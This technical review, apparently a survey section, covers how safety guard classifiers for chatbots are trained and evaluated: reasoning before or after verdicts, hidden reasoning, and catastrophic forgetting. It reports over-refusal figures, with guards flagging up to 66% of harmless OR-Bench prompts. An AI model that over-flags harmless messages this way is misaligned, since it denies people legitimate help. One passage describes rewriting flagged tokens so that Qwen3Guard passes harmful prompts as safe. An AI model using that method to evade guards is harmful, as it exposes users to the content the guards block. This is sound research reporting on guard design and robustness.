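The guards in the table differ in base model and training data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of predicting text from labels. Lek and colleagues compared scoring the text with predicting the verdict directly, using the same base model. For the direct method, they gave LLaDA-Guard's trained weights the conversation followed by a hidden verdict, and took the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at that position. On five test sets, the direct method had an average F1 of 79.2, compared with 83.3 for scoring the text. (The paper lists 86.0 as the average for scoring the text, but its listed differences give 83.3.) The area under the precision-recall curve was 88.9 for the direct method and 91.6 for scoring the text.

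Most of the F1 gain came from two sets of chatbot responses, where scoring the text was 8.8 and 7.7 points better. On the three sets of user prompts, it was 0.2 to 1.9 points better.

This experiment compares two ways of getting a verdict from the same trained model, not two ways of training one. Lek and colleagues describe training LLaDA-Guard by hiding parts of prompts and responses, so the model was probably not trained specifically to fill in a verdict. A fairer test would fine-tune LLaDA on the same 40,000 examples to predict the verdict directly. That model would probably score higher than 79.2, so the 4-point gap likely overstates how much the training objective contributes. On prompts, where the direct method is already within 2 points, the objective may contribute very little.

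The comparison also gives no calibration error for the direct method. LLaDA-Guard's low error could come from its base model, its training data or its averaging over several masks. On validation data from Aegis 2.0, averaging over more than one mask consistently lowered the error.

There is better evidence that the method keeps a guard from judging a response by its prompt, the fault seen in the earlier tests with blank responses. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 21 for Llama Guard 3, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard scores only the response's tokens, which probably explains the smaller effect. But the share changed by only 0.4 points for NVIDIA's NemoGuard, even though it predicts verdicts directly. NemoGuard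 has a separate template for judging responses, so a developer can fix most of this problem with a template.

The score is also a sum over tokens, so LLaDA-Guard can identify the words that made a message look unsafe. Lek and colleagues hid one token at a time, measured how far the score fell, and had the model replace the tokens that lowered it most, under the label "safe". At the largest editing budget, Qwen3Guard classified 60.7% of the rewritten prompts as safe, compared with 53.0% when the tokens were chosen by the model's attention weights. The average combines 99% on XSTest with 17% on OpenAI's moderation data. The rewrites can also change the subject. For example, a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world became one about understanding the concept of the universe.

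LLaDA-Guard runs the model six times per message, once for each combination of two labels and three masks, while an ordinary guard needs one run to score a verdict token. The runs can happen in parallel, but Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation can be a burden for services with heavy traffic. They tested only English text with safe-or-unsafe labels and did not try new policies.

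### A reason after the verdict

Another way to enrich the training target is to add text after the verdict token. Alderete and colleagues trained some versions of their 400-million-parameter decoder to write "safe" or "unsafe" and then a one-sentence reason. Because the verdict comes first, the reason cannot influence it in use, and a developer can stop generation before the reason begins. During training, however, the model predicts the reason from the same internal states that it computes for the verdict, so the loss on the reason also changes the parameters that produce the verdict.

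Aegis 2.0 contains no written reasons, so the team had a larger model, Ministral 3 8B Instruct, write one for each training prompt. They gave it the prompt and the human label, and told it to name the specific request and not to repeat the label. Adding the reason raised the number of tokens that carry a loss from 2 to an average of 37 per example. The team checked 50 of the reasons and found none that would have fitted another prompt with the same label.

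The 4-point gain under LoRA had a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.4 points. With full fine-tuning, the gain was 1.3 points, and the interval just included zero. Both methods ended at about 82.6%, so the reasons removed LoRA's earlier disadvantage.

The gain could have come from the longer target, the agreement between reason and label, or the content of the reason. To separate these causes, the team retrained the LoRA decoder with substitutes for the reason. The table gives percentages for balanced accuracy on Aegis 2.0 and over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

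| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2 | 58.1 |
| A reason for another prompt, with any label | 80.3 | 44.3 |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7 | 29.1 |

Lengthening the target with a fixed sentence did not help. The model learned the sentence within a few hundred steps, and after that the sentence added almost no loss. Training on reasons taken from other prompts kept 42% of the gain in accuracy, or 60% if those prompts had the same label. The model could not predict these reasons from the prompt, so they kept adding to the loss until the end of training. The rest of the gain required a reason about the prompt itself.

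Over-refusal fell by 37 points with the prompt's own reasons, although the confidence interval is wide, from 24 to 50. Recall on OR-Bench's toxic prompts rose from 81.8% to 88.4%, so the guard was not just flagging less of everything. It still flagged nearly 30% of the harmless prompts.

The verdict-only decoder may be too weak a baseline, because the team did not tune its learning rate. It reached 80.4% at half the rate, and compared with that score, the gain from reasons would be only 2.3 points. The version with reasons might also have improved at the lower rate, but the team did not retrain it. The 80.4% also matches the score with reasons taken from arbitrary other prompts, so the apparent benefit of mismatched reasons may come entirely from the learning rate. The substitute runs used a later version of the code, and Alderete and colleagues warn that a shift of less than half a point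 between versions could change how they classified each result.

The reasons also came from a model about twenty times larger than the decoder. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's information about the prompts, which human labels could not supply. All the reasons came from that one model, so the experiment doesn't show how much their quality matters.

### Evidence from other classification tasks

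In an earlier study, *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024), small models trained on labels and explanations written by a larger model also did better when the explanation came after the label than before it. Alderete and colleagues report that shuffling the words of each explanation in that study preserved most of the gain. In their own experiment, reasons taken from other prompts preserved only part of the gain, which suggests that using words specific to the example matters more than their order.

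In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations on five-point scales for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic. They used 10,000 training conversations from each of six datasets. Adding explanations to the training targets lowered the test loss on the ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and scale. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after the first pass through the data, while the test loss of models trained with explanations stayed stable.

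Some sequences of random words also helped, if they shared vocabulary with the real explanations. Shah and colleagues conclude that the extra text can act as regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training labels. Alderete and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since unpredictable reasons helped and a fixed sentence did not. However, a lower test loss may reflect less overconfidence rather than more correct ratings. The same group of language models produced both the ratings and the explanations in Shah and colleagues' data, which may have made the explanations unusually informative about the ratings.

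### Training with reasoning and leaving it out

In *DT-Guard*, a July 2026 preprint from Ant Group, Liu, Miao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model on reasoning that leads up to the labels. In use, the model skips the reasoning and writes only three labels: an intent (normal, risky or attack), a category of harm and a safety verdict. The verdict comes last, so it can still depend on the intent and category the model has just written.

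The training set has 811,897 prompts and responses from existing safety datasets. A larger model, GLM-5.1, wrote the reasoning and the new labels. When its safety label differed from the original, it judged the example three more times. The team marked the example "borderline" if those three votes were split and sent it to human experts if they were unanimous.

The table gives each training version's average F1 over ten sets of prompts and seven sets of responses. The guard wrote only labels in every test. Both later stages build on the version in the fifth row.

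| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No intent labels, no reasoning | 0.851 |
| Intent labels, no reasoning | 0.856 |
| Intent labels, reasoning in every example | 0.828 |
| Intent labels, reasoning in half the examples | 0.840 |
| Intent labels, reasoning in all borderline examples and half the others | 0.860 |
| Extra training on persistent errors | 0.864 |
| Preference training on inconsistent cases | 0.878 |

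Putting reasoning into every example made the guard worse. More than half of the drop on prompts came from one test set, the HarmBench prompts, where F1 fell from 0.995 to 0.805. Liu, Miao and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between training and use. The model had learned to give labels after reasoning, but in the test it had to give them straight after the message. Alderete and colleagues avoided this mismatch by placing the verdict first, so every training example included a verdict that directly followed the prompt.

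The best mixture of examples beat training without reasoning by only 0.004. It gained 0.012 on responses and lost 0.004 on prompts. The preprint gives one figure for each version and no estimate of variation between runs, so this difference could be due to chance.

The later stages gave larger gains. The team had the guard judge training examples three times. Examples it got wrong every time went into further supervised training with reasoning. Examples with both right and wrong answers went into direct preference optimisation, which compares a correct output $y^+$ with an incorrect one $y^-$:

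$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the guard makes the correct output more probable relative to the incorrect one. This stage raised the average F1 by 0.014, more than any other step.

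The outputs in both later stages included reasoning, but the team did not run the same stages on a guard trained only on labels. The gain could come from extra training on difficult examples rather than from the reasoning. DT-Guard's final score is 0.020 above Qwen3Guard 8B's, a model twice its size. The version trained on intent labels without reasoning was already within 0.002 of Qwen3Guard 8B.

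## Whether reasoning before the verdict improves it

DT-Guard was trained on written reasoning but doesn't write any when it classifies messages. Other guards write out their reasoning for every message before giving the verdict. The probability of the verdict token then depends on the reasoning as well as the message, so the model can in principle work out what a user wants, compare that with the policy and correct an initial mistake. Writing the reasoning makes the guard much slower, and researchers disagree about whether it improves the verdicts.

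### The case for reasoning first

Most later studies use GuardReasoner as their example. Liu, Gao and colleagues released it in January 2025, on the premise that a guard model is more accurate and trustworthy when it reasons step by step. It comes in versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each exchange, it judges whether the request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused it, and whether the response is harmful.

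Its training had two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to write out its reasoning and then give the three labels, using about 127,500 exchanges with some 460,000 reasoning steps. Direct preference optimisation on hard examples then trained it to favour reasoning that ended in correct labels.

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a faster alternative, reports the following F1 scores (in per cent) and times per input.

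| Guard | Harmful requests | Refusals | Harmful responses | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | – | 65.1 | 29 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.8 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 74 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 77.6 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 425 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.0 | 89.9 | 81.0 | 792 |

The larger GuardReasoner beats Llama Guard 3 by 12 points on requests and 16 on responses. But WildGuard, which gives its labels without reasoning, also beats Llama Guard 3 by most of that margin. About two thirds of GuardReasoner's training examples come from WildGuard's training set, so its lead over Llama Guard 3 may come more from the data than from the reasoning. GuardReasoner beats WildGuard by about 3 points on both requests and responses, and the two also have different base models.

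### Three premises against it

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a single-author preprint from June, Na (2026) argues that a guard gains no accuracy from reasoning. Na assumes that moderation is a bounded labelling task, in which the guard only has to choose among a few labels. As evidence, Na found a single direction in an encoder's internal states that separated harmful from harmless text with a ROC-AUC of 0.926. However, the encoder has already processed the whole message by the time it reaches those states, so this result doesn't show that the task is easy. Having few possible answers doesn't show that either, since judging whether a proof is valid can be hard even though the answer is only yes or no.

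Na also assumes that written reasoning helps mainly on multi-step problems, citing Sprague and colleagues (2025), who found large gains almost only on mathematical and symbolic tasks. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found a different pattern when models of up to 14 billion parameters judged whether another model's answer was correct. Thirteen judges gave one verdict within 10 tokens and another after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Eight of them were more accurate with the quick verdict on maths, and eight were more accurate with reasoning on general questions. Reasoning raised the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-4B, from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a pronoun refers to.

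The judges were given the correct answer, so judging maths often only required comparing two numbers. Reasoning seems to help when the judge still has to work something out, whatever the subject. Deciding what an ambiguous message means may be more like WinoGrande than like comparing numbers. But Laddha and colleagues did not train their judges to give verdicts, and training might teach a model to make the same inference without writing it down.

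Na's remaining premise is that the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes the reasoning. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the guard's internal state at the point where it gives its verdict. When Na applied the probe to states from early in the reasoning, its average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67, almost the same as at the verdict.

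Neither test shows that the reasoning has no effect. A guard could give the same verdict nearly every time and still need the reasoning to reach it. The average could also have stayed flat at 0.67 because increases on some messages cancelled out decreases on others. A direct test of the premise would compare a guard's verdicts with and without the reasoning.

### One base model, with and without reasoning

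Na's main experiment tests the conclusion without relying on the premises. Na trained two versions of the 1.24-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on GuardReasoner's data, one to write the reasoning and then the labels, and the other to write only the labels. Both had one pass through the data with the same optimiser and schedule, and Na repeated each with three random seeds. The score is the average F1 over GuardReasoner's three questions, on 13 test sets.

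| Model | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5, 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT encoder, 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The Llama versions performed equally well. Na gives less weight to the 7-point gap on T5, which may come from this older model's trouble continuing its own imperfect text. The encoder, which Na released as LeanGuard, cannot write reasoning but scored highest.

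With only three runs per version, Na could have missed a small effect. Na reports standard deviations of up to 0.4 points between runs, which would make the 95% interval for the difference on Llama extend about 0.9 points either way. A single pass through the training data may also be too short for a model to learn to reason well. The published 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which had the extra preference training, scored 82.05 on the same tests, 0.63 more than the version trained on labels. Na concludes that the same result holds for 3-billion-parameter models, but trained no label-only model of that size.

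Na also claims that LeanGuard is robust to corrupted training labels and strict thresholds. LeanGuard still scored 80.56 after Na corrupted 30% of the training labels, but Na did not train a reasoning guard on those labels, so the result does not show which kind of guard copes better with them. When Na set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless messages, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught only 10.1%. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because LeanGuard is an encoder and the reasoning guard is a decoder three times its size.

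### The same question on shared models

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues), an October 2025 preprint from Apple, compared verdicts with and without prior reasoning in the same models. With reasoning, the model wrote its reasoning first, and the team then appended the opening of the verdict and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". Without reasoning, the team appended the opening straight after the message. For models that reason by default, they inserted an empty reasoning section.

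The table gives averages over nine safety test sets, in per cent. The team fine-tuned the first model on GuardReasoner's data and only prompted the others.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5 | 65.8 | 21.7 | 3.5 |
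| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 | 78.9 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in seven of the nine models, usually by less than 3 points, and lowered recall at the strict threshold in all nine. So the gap in Na's comparison probably isn't due to architecture alone.

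Some of the accuracy gain may not reflect better judgement. Accuracy was measured at a threshold of 0.5, and ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell with reasoning in seven of the nine models. On OpenAI's moderation data, reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 67% to 81% but lowered its ROC-AUC from 0.950 to 0.921. The scores given without reasoning ranked the messages better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for them. A developer could probably have gained much of that accuracy by moving the threshold.

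The fine-tuned model was also at a disadvantage in the direct mode because it had apparently learned to give verdicts only after reasoning. The same mismatch between training and use hurt DT-Guard. Na's label-only model was trained to give direct verdicts, which may be why Na found no accuracy gain from reasoning while Chegini and colleagues found a gain of almost 4 points.

Reasoning changes many verdicts in models without guard training. In Llama 3 8B, it mostly shifted them towards "safe". The model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts in the direct mode. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 safe texts that it had previously cleared. Its overall accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, so reasoning must also have made it miss many unsafe texts that it had caught in the direct mode.

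### Why reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1

Chegini and colleagues attribute the lost recall to extreme scores. With reasoning, the fine-tuned model gave most texts a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those it got wrong. Without reasoning, more of its scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7.

At a threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. If its extreme scores had ranked the flagged texts at random, cutting the false positive rate to 1% would have kept only about one in 15 correct flags, for a recall of about 5%. The measured recall at that rate was 13.8%, so the scores still carry some information about which flagged texts are unsafe, but scores given directly, without reasoning, reached 40%.

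The rules of probability explain why this can happen. Let $r$ be a piece of reasoning that the model might write about a message $x$. Averaged over everything it might write, the probability of "unsafe" is

$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$$

The guard writes one piece of reasoning and outputs only the probability of the verdict given that reasoning. Suppose it has a 70% chance of writing reasoning that concludes a message is unsafe, and the verdict always follows the conclusion. The overall probability of an unsafe verdict is then 0.7, but each run gives a score of 0 or 1. The score doesn't reflect the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, because that uncertainty is now about which reasoning the guard will write. Decision certainty is therefore close to 1 in every run, even though the runs disagree.

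Averaging the scores of many runs would recover the 0.7, but it would take many times the compute. Averaging may not help much with GuardReasoner, because Na's figure of 5.08% suggests that most messages get the same verdict in nearly every run.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely language models spread their probability over the possible grades when grading the quality of a text, for example from 1 to 9. Reasoning narrowed the distribution in all 12 comparisons. For GPT-4o, the average standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

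A narrow distribution matters most when the user wants a fine-grained score. Wang and colleagues used the average grade, weighted by probability, to pick the better of two texts. Judges without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy on a general benchmark by 6.6 points with the average grade, but only 2.6 with the single most likely grade. But smaller models did much worse without reasoning when they had to name the better text outright instead of grading each one, and one fell from 75% to 33%. None of these models was trained as a safety guard, but the reasoning guard described earlier also had nearly all its scores at zero or one.

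Chegini and colleagues also tracked how the score changed during reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the verdict. In one example, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average score across a model's false positives rose in the same way. Part of this rise comes from how the texts were selected, since a false positive is by definition a safe text whose score ended above 0.5. A fair test would also track the messages that the model classified correctly.

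Two remedies recovered part of the loss. Averaging the scores from both modes gave Qwen2.5 32B an accuracy of 82.2% and a recall of 33.0% at the strict threshold. Each figure was close to that of the better mode, but the developer has to run both modes. Instructing QwQ to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. Even with such instructions, the direct mode did better overall.

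### Reasoning without text

Some researchers accept that written reasoning is wasteful but think the extra computation is useful. RealGuard, from an August 2026 preprint, reasons in its internal states and writes nothing until the labels. At each step, it feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of a token. It stops reasoning when the probability of an end-of-reasoning marker passes a threshold.

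Liu, Li and colleagues started from GuardReasoner's trained models and removed the written reasoning in three stages, one for each question the models answer. For comparison, they trained the same models further on labels alone and on written reasoning. The table gives the average F1 over the three questions.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GuardReasoner | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
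| Further training with written reasoning | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Further training on labels alone | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Hidden reasoning, introduced all at once | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
| Hidden reasoning, introduced in stages | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

Hidden reasoning scored 1.19, 1.43 and 2.07 points higher than labels alone. Written reasoning scored about half a point higher than labels alone at two sizes and slightly lower at the third, which is close to Na's result. The largest model took 57 milliseconds per input with hidden reasoning, while GuardReasoner took 792.

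Much of the gain comes from detecting refusals, where hidden reasoning scored 2.6 to 3.0 points higher than labels alone at every size. On the two questions about harm, the average gain was 0.5, 0.7 or 1.7 points, depending on size. These comparisons use single runs, though the full system's average score varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between seeds.

It isn't clear how much reasoning the hidden steps do. The largest model used an average of 1.6 of them in place of about 270 tokens of text. Part of the benefit could come from the written reasoning that remains in the training target during the early stages, much as training on reasons placed after the verdict helped a guard that never wrote them in use. However, the version that introduced hidden reasoning all at once had no such text and still beat training on labels alone by 0.7 to 1.1 points. Every model in the table began as GuardReasoner,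 which had already learned from written reasoning, so the experiment can't show how a guard with hidden reasoning compares with one that learned only from labels.

### Arguing both readings

A guard model that decides first and then justifies its verdict might do better if it also had to argue the other side. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, July 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard model that writes three passages before its verdict. The first makes the strongest plausible case that the prompt is innocent, the second makes the strongest case that it is harmful, and the third weighs both cases against the prompt's wording. The model generates its own training examples of this reasoning, so it doesn't need a larger model to write them.

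ARBITER also splits the output into components and weights each one's loss by its importance, which keeps the long reasoning from dominating the short label. In an average output from the largest GuardReasoner, about 269 of the 285 tokens are reasoning, so a loss averaged over all tokens would give the labels and their formatting only about 6% of the weight.

In a follow-up preprint from October, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) compare ARBITER with guards that do not reason. On test data from the same source as its training data, ARBITER has almost no advantage over the best-matched guards. Its F1 on Aegis 2.0 is 87.2, against 86.8 for a Llama-based guard trained on the same set. On WildGuard's test data, its F1 is 89.1, against 88.9 for WildGuard.

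Results are mixed on data from sources other than the training data. The version trained on Aegis 2.0 beats the Llama-based guard by 2.1 points on WildGuard's data, while the version trained on WildGuard's data ties with WildGuard on Aegis 2.0. ARBITER leads LEG, a lightweight guard without reasoning, by 0.3 to 6.3 points on unfamiliar data. These results are compatible with reasoning helping on unfamiliar prompts, but they don't establish that it does, because the guards also differ in other ways and the follow-up does not report results for a copy of ARBITER trained only on labels.

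The follow-up's system, LR-Guard, replaces ARBITER's three passages with 32 learned tokens, which the model processes in a single pass. During training, it learns to match both ARBITER's internal states at each stage and the correct labels. Its F1 was higher than ARBITER's in six of nine combinations of training and test data. Processing one message at a time, it took 0.07 seconds to reach a decision, compared with 9.4 seconds for ARBITER. When Islam and colleagues swapped in the hidden states from a message with the opposite label, the probability of the correct verdict generally fell, so the model does use those states. A guard can apparently keep most of any benefit ARBITER gets from considering both readings without writing them out.

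### Reasons for a reviewer

Even if a written reason never changes a verdict, it can show a moderator handling an appeal which part of a message the guard flagged. Na accepts that some services may decide the extra text is worth generating for this purpose. These services need the text only for cases that someone reviews, so the guard can give its verdict first and generate a reason on request.

A plausible explanation of a verdict may not describe what caused it. RealGuard has a separate model that writes explanations from the conversation and the guard's hidden states. For the largest guard, a judge model rated 87.7% of these explanations acceptable, and human reviewers agreed with the judge in about 95% of a sample of cases. But a version given only the conversation reached 83.8%, so most of the explanations' acceptability comes from the conversation rather than the guard's states. Liu,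 Li and colleagues also show a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict, which could mislead a reviewer who trusts it.

### Policies that would favour reasoning

Na expects reasoning to help with policies that have several steps, rules that combine, or facts that the guard must look up. For example, if a policy bans recommending more than a maximum daily dose unless the user is a clinician, the guard has to find the dose, convert the units, multiply by the number of doses a day and check the exception. A policy that lists categories such as "violence" or "sexual content" rarely requires this kind of reasoning.

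The best evidence for that expectation comes from the other half of *Reasoning's Razor*, where the models checked whether an answer agreed with a source document. Reasoning raised QwQ's accuracy from 60% to 90% on FinanceBench, which uses questions about company finances, and from 55% to 80% on DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic over a passage.

On such tasks, reasoning can even help at strict thresholds when few of the extreme scores are wrong. For questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the ordinary threshold, and reasoning raised its recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 27% to 71%. On PubMedQA, another medical dataset, it wrongly flagged 28% with reasoning, and its recall at the same strict threshold fell from 54% to 24%.

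Little in the guard comparisons above resembles the dose policy. The guards mostly judge whether a short text is harmful or whether a chatbot refused, and Na suggests that these test sets may be too easy for reasoning to help. A service with a long, conditional policy would have to use its own cases to compare a reasoning guard with a label-only guard trained on the same data.

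## What happens to the model's other abilities

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After verdict training, its most visible form is format specialisation, in which the model answers unrelated questions with its training labels. This is a problem for models that still need to write free text, such as a guard model that gives its verdict first and a reason only on request, or a model that both chats and classifies, as LaMDA did.

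### Why training on verdicts changes other answers

The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on verdicts also changes its answers to other prompts, such as requests for a translation or a recipe. The loss doesn't measure those answers, so a change that improves the verdicts lowers the loss even if it makes the other answers worse.

In the output layer, for example, one training step on an "unsafe" message adds a multiple of that message's final internal state $f$ to the row for "unsafe". On an unrelated prompt with state $f'$, this raises the logit of "unsafe" in proportion to $f \cdot f'$. If both states have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3, the logit rises 30% as much on the unrelated prompt as on the training message. A "safe" example does the same for "safe", so over many examples both logits rise on prompts unrelated to safety.

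Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, an October preprint, worked out a similar effect for a small network that stores facts. The network represents the subject of each fact by a vector

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is common to all subjects, $e_i$ is a random vector particular to one of them, and $\alpha$ sets how much the subjects have in common. The product of two such vectors is about $\alpha$. While the network trains on new facts, the internal state of every old fact therefore moves as well, at the rate

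$$\dot{h}_{\text{old}} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' states. If the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, the gradients largely cancel. If the answers all lie in one part of it, the gradients agree and push every old fact towards that part. Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than verdicts, but verdict training looks like an extreme case, since all its answers come from two tokens.

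### Erased, hidden or untouched

A guard model that answers a trivia question with "safe" may have lost the answer, or its parameters may still encode the answer while its training makes it output a label. A guard model may also give labels only when prompted with its own template and answer everything else as before.

To tell these cases apart, a developer can first ask the question in an ordinary prompt. If the answer is as good as before training, the ability is intact outside the template. If the model gives a label instead, the developer can try another prompt, or retrain the model briefly on examples in the old format and test it on questions left out of the retraining. The ability was hidden if it returns quickly, and erased if relearning it takes at least as long as teaching it to a model that never had it.

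*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) applied the retraining test to a model that had learned one set of facts and then a second. Accuracy on the first set fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Retraining on half of the first set brought accuracy back to nearly 100%, or to 96% when the retraining came at the end of the second task. The model had therefore retained almost all of the facts it seemed to have forgotten, but could not access them before retraining.

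*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes such results to the influence of the first few tokens on the rest of the output. Suppose verdict training moves 95% of the first-token probability on a trivia question to "safe" and "unsafe" and changes nothing else. Every ordinary answer becomes 20 times less likely, so a test that scores only the most likely answer would give the model zero, even though the ordinary answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

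Hidden abilities can also return without retraining on old material. When Palit and colleagues trained a model only on new facts whose answers all came from one part of the vocabulary, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. In a pretrained language model, they restored recall of old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. But recall recovered on its own only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers. A message contains a good deal of information about its safety label, so longer training on verdicts probably wouldn't restore a guard model's other abilities.

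### The True/False experiment

In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) identified format specialisation in mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter Google model with no instruction training. They fine-tuned it on RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs, to answer only "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from the other. During training they also tested it on other tasks, with one worked example in each prompt.

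After 300 steps of training on RTE, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its English-to-German translations were too. Although 300 steps is few, the model had already gone through the data almost eight times by then, because each step used 64 examples and RTE has only 2,490.

The table gives scores before and after training. The measures differ between rows, but higher is always better. The last column gives scores for the two-stage remedy described below.

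| Test | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | Two-stage fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (similar to RTE) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| WiC (true-or-false questions on word meaning) | 49.7 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Web Questions | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of all eight tests | 17.5 | 15.4 | 20.1 |

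The average fell by only 2 points because the gain on CB, whose answers have nearly the same format as RTE's, offset the collapse elsewhere. An average over benchmarks can therefore hide format specialisation if some of them use labels as answers.

Training on OpenbookQA, where the answers are the letters A to D, brought all eight scores to zero or almost zero. One of these was the score on WiC, where guessing between the two answers would give about 50%. Answers in the wrong format would explain a score so far below chance, but poor judgement alone would not.

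Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model learns the format first, as the gradient of the loss suggests. They shuffled the labels in RTE, which left nothing to learn but the format, and compared the resulting gradient with the ordinary one. At the start, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. By step 400, when the model was answering nearly all the trivia questions with labels, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

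The loss seems to depend heavily on the model. After fine-tuning on English-to-French translation, mT5's score on TriviaQA fell from 17.6 to almost zero. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM, a decoder like most current guards, fell only from 44.7 to 37.1 after training on the same task. Wang and colleagues do not report a True/False experiment on PaLM, so label training may harm a decoder less than mT5's collapse suggests.

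### Letting a prompt absorb the format

ProMoT aims to prevent this loss by keeping the format out of the model's own weights. The first stage freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a series of 100 vectors placed before the input where word vectors would normally be. Because the format is learned first, most of it should end up in these vectors. The second stage freezes the soft prompt and fine-tunes the model with the prompt still attached. After training, the prompt is used only for the trained task and removed for everything else.

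On RTE, ProMoT scored 92.8% and standard fine-tuning scored 92.1%, a difference of two examples out of 277. With ProMoT, mT5 kept its ability to answer trivia questions and wrote slightly better summaries, but its German translation score still halved. Training the soft prompt before the model was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained them together, the TriviaQA score fell to 0.8, about the same as with a fixed random prompt. LoRA was a poor substitute for the soft prompt in the first stage. After training on French translation, the LoRA version scored about 5 on TriviaQA and the soft-prompt version about 14.

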